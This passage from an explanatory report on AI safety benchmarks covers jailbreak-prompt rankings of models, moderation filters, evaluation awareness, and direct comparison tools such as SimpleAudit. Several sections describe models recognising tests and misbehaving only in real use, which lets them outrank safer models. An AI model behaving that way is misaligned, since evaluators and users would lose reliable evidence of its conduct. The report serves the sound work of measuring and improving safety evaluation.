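| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 10th, 6th |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 11th, 7th |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 12th, 13th |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | 13th, 11th |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 14th, 14th |

Naphade reports that the companies' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the two perfect scores measure the filters, not how either model would respond to a request that got through. The scores still have some practical value, because a customer who uses the same service is protected by the filter. But since all the prompts are attacks, a filter that blocked every message from every user would also score 1.00.

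The bottom of the table is more informative, since Mistral Large came last on both sets by a wide margin. The order in the middle is much less stable. Among the ten models from Kimi K2 to GPT-4o, 15 of the 45 pairs changed places. Chance explains some of these changes, since six models scored between 0.61 and 0.67, and each model's score on the 670 new English prompts has a standard error of up to about 0.02. But chance can't easily explain the drops of about 0.2 for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Those models may have learned to refuse the old prompts specifically, or the new wording may have exposed a weakness that the old wording didn't.

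A new model can also be outside the tested range even if its score isn't perfect, just as a prisoner with an unusual record can be. For example, if a model can work for hours with tools, a test of single replies misses much of what it might do wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

The fourth premise fails if a model recognises that it is in a test and changes its behaviour. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability using 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation.

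The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best. Small differences between models are uncertain, because the choice of questions alone could change an AUC by up to 0.08.

Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast between OpenAI's usual tests and real ChatGPT conversations, using GPT-5.2. The alignment tests in the table below check whether a model deceives, cheats or pursues its own goals.

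| Sign of evaluation awareness | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the record a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning says it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 61.9% to 76.0% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

Tests were often easy to spot because they looked like exam questions or required a file called "solution.py". In simulated deployments, which reuse real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. More realistic tests therefore reduce the problem considerably, at least for chat.

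Reading a model's output isn't enough to rule out evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found internal activity in each that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign that the model recognized it was being tested. The internal activity also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing.

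Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition, and treat their results as an upper limit on how often models would notice without being asked. They cite earlier experiments in which strengthening or weakening the internal signal of recognition changed safety-related behaviour, which gives some support to the concern that recognising a test affects how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness researchers measured. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

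Evaluation awareness distorts a ranking most when it affects models differently. Suppose model A misbehaves in 2% of conversations, real or test. Model B misbehaves in 4% of real conversations, but it recognises three-quarters of tests and never misbehaves in those. It therefore misbehaves in 1% of tests and ranks as safer than model A, although it is twice as likely to misbehave in real use. If model A also recognised three-quarters of tests and never misbehaved in them, it would misbehave in 0.5% of tests and the ranking would be correct. Newer models tend to be better at recognising tests, so comparisons between old and new models are especially prone to this error.

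### Keeping the old test

Some researchers want to keep a test unchanged so they can follow trends. If both the prompts and the models change, nobody can tell which changed the scores. A fixed test also lets a new developer compare its model with results going back years, as long as the judge and scoring rules stay the same too.

Old tests are most useful for finding bad models. Leaked prompts generally raise a model's score, as does behaving well only when tested. A low score is therefore harder to explain away than a high one, although a model might behave worse in a test if it realises that its actions have no real consequences. Mistral Large's score of 0.30 on prompts that had been public for some time still gives a buyer good reason to investigate the model before using it.

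A buyer can therefore use an old test as a coarse screen, to set aside or examine more closely the models that do much worse than the rest. The buyer shouldn't use small differences among the models that pass to decide which is safest.

### Refreshing the prompts

One reason to use new prompts is that attacks and laws change. Naphade's system searched recent regulations and added 21 kinds of risk, including the theft of AI models' weights and cyberattacks that an AI carries out alone. A 2024 test that doesn't cover a risk can't measure how well a model handles it. New prompts also can't have been in the training data of models released before the prompts were written, although that advantage disappears once the prompts are public.

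Naphade ran the same models on both sets of prompts, and their scores were 0.06 lower on average on the new set. But the changes ranged from a rise of 0.03 to a fall of 0.20, so adding 0.06 to every new score wouldn't make it comparable with an old one. To compare a new model with an older one, evaluators should run both on the new prompts.

The refreshed test uses only one technique for getting past a model's defences, an appeal to authority, and related AI models wrote the prompts and judged the answers. It can still support a provisional order for models that are far enough apart. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked above Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.3 above GPT-4o, by at least 0.15 on both sets. Buyers can use that order for this kind of request until the next refresh. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places, so treating them as tied would be more sensible.

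### Comparing candidates directly

A third option doesn't use the history of earlier models. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) imagine a Norwegian public agency that must choose a model although no suitable safety test exists in Norwegian. The agency needs to know which candidate does better in the situations it expects, which doesn't require a universal safety score. It can test all the candidates under the same conditions.

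In the tool SimpleAudit, one AI model plays the user, the candidate model responds, and a third model judges the conversation. The judge grades each scenario from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The score is the average grade multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0 to 100. The tool also reports the share of scenarios graded 0, because a good average can hide a few severe failures.

Gautam and colleagues had no labelled outcomes, so they checked the measuring tool in three other ways.

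- They compared normal models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With reliable auditors and judges, the AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00.
- They checked what the scores depended on. The choice of candidate explained more of the variation (a partial η² of 0.52) than the model playing the user (0.28) or the judge (0.25).
- They ran each test ten times. For normal models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points from it.

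The first check is necessary but easy to pass, because removing a model's refusals makes a much larger difference than an agency is likely to find between two commercial models. The third check makes the scores look more stable than they are, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. If the runs vary independently, the 8.3 points imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average and 5 points for the difference between two models. A 20-point difference would then be convincing, but a 5-point one could easily be chance. The validation also used only eight scenarios, and the ranking might change with another eight.

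Scores also depend on which AI models serve as auditor and judge. The smallest judge gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that a leading model rated severe. Gautam and colleagues required the auditor and judge to be at least as capable as the model being tested, which will be difficult for an agency that wants to test the newest models on its own equipment.

When researchers used the tool to compare Borealis and Gemma 3 for Norwegian public services, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk, so they advise against reducing the results to a single ranking. The method can compare the models only under the tested conditions, and it can't certify that either is safe to use. An agency that changes the scenarios, auditor or judge is measuring with a different tool, so it has to run the older model again before comparing it with a newer one.
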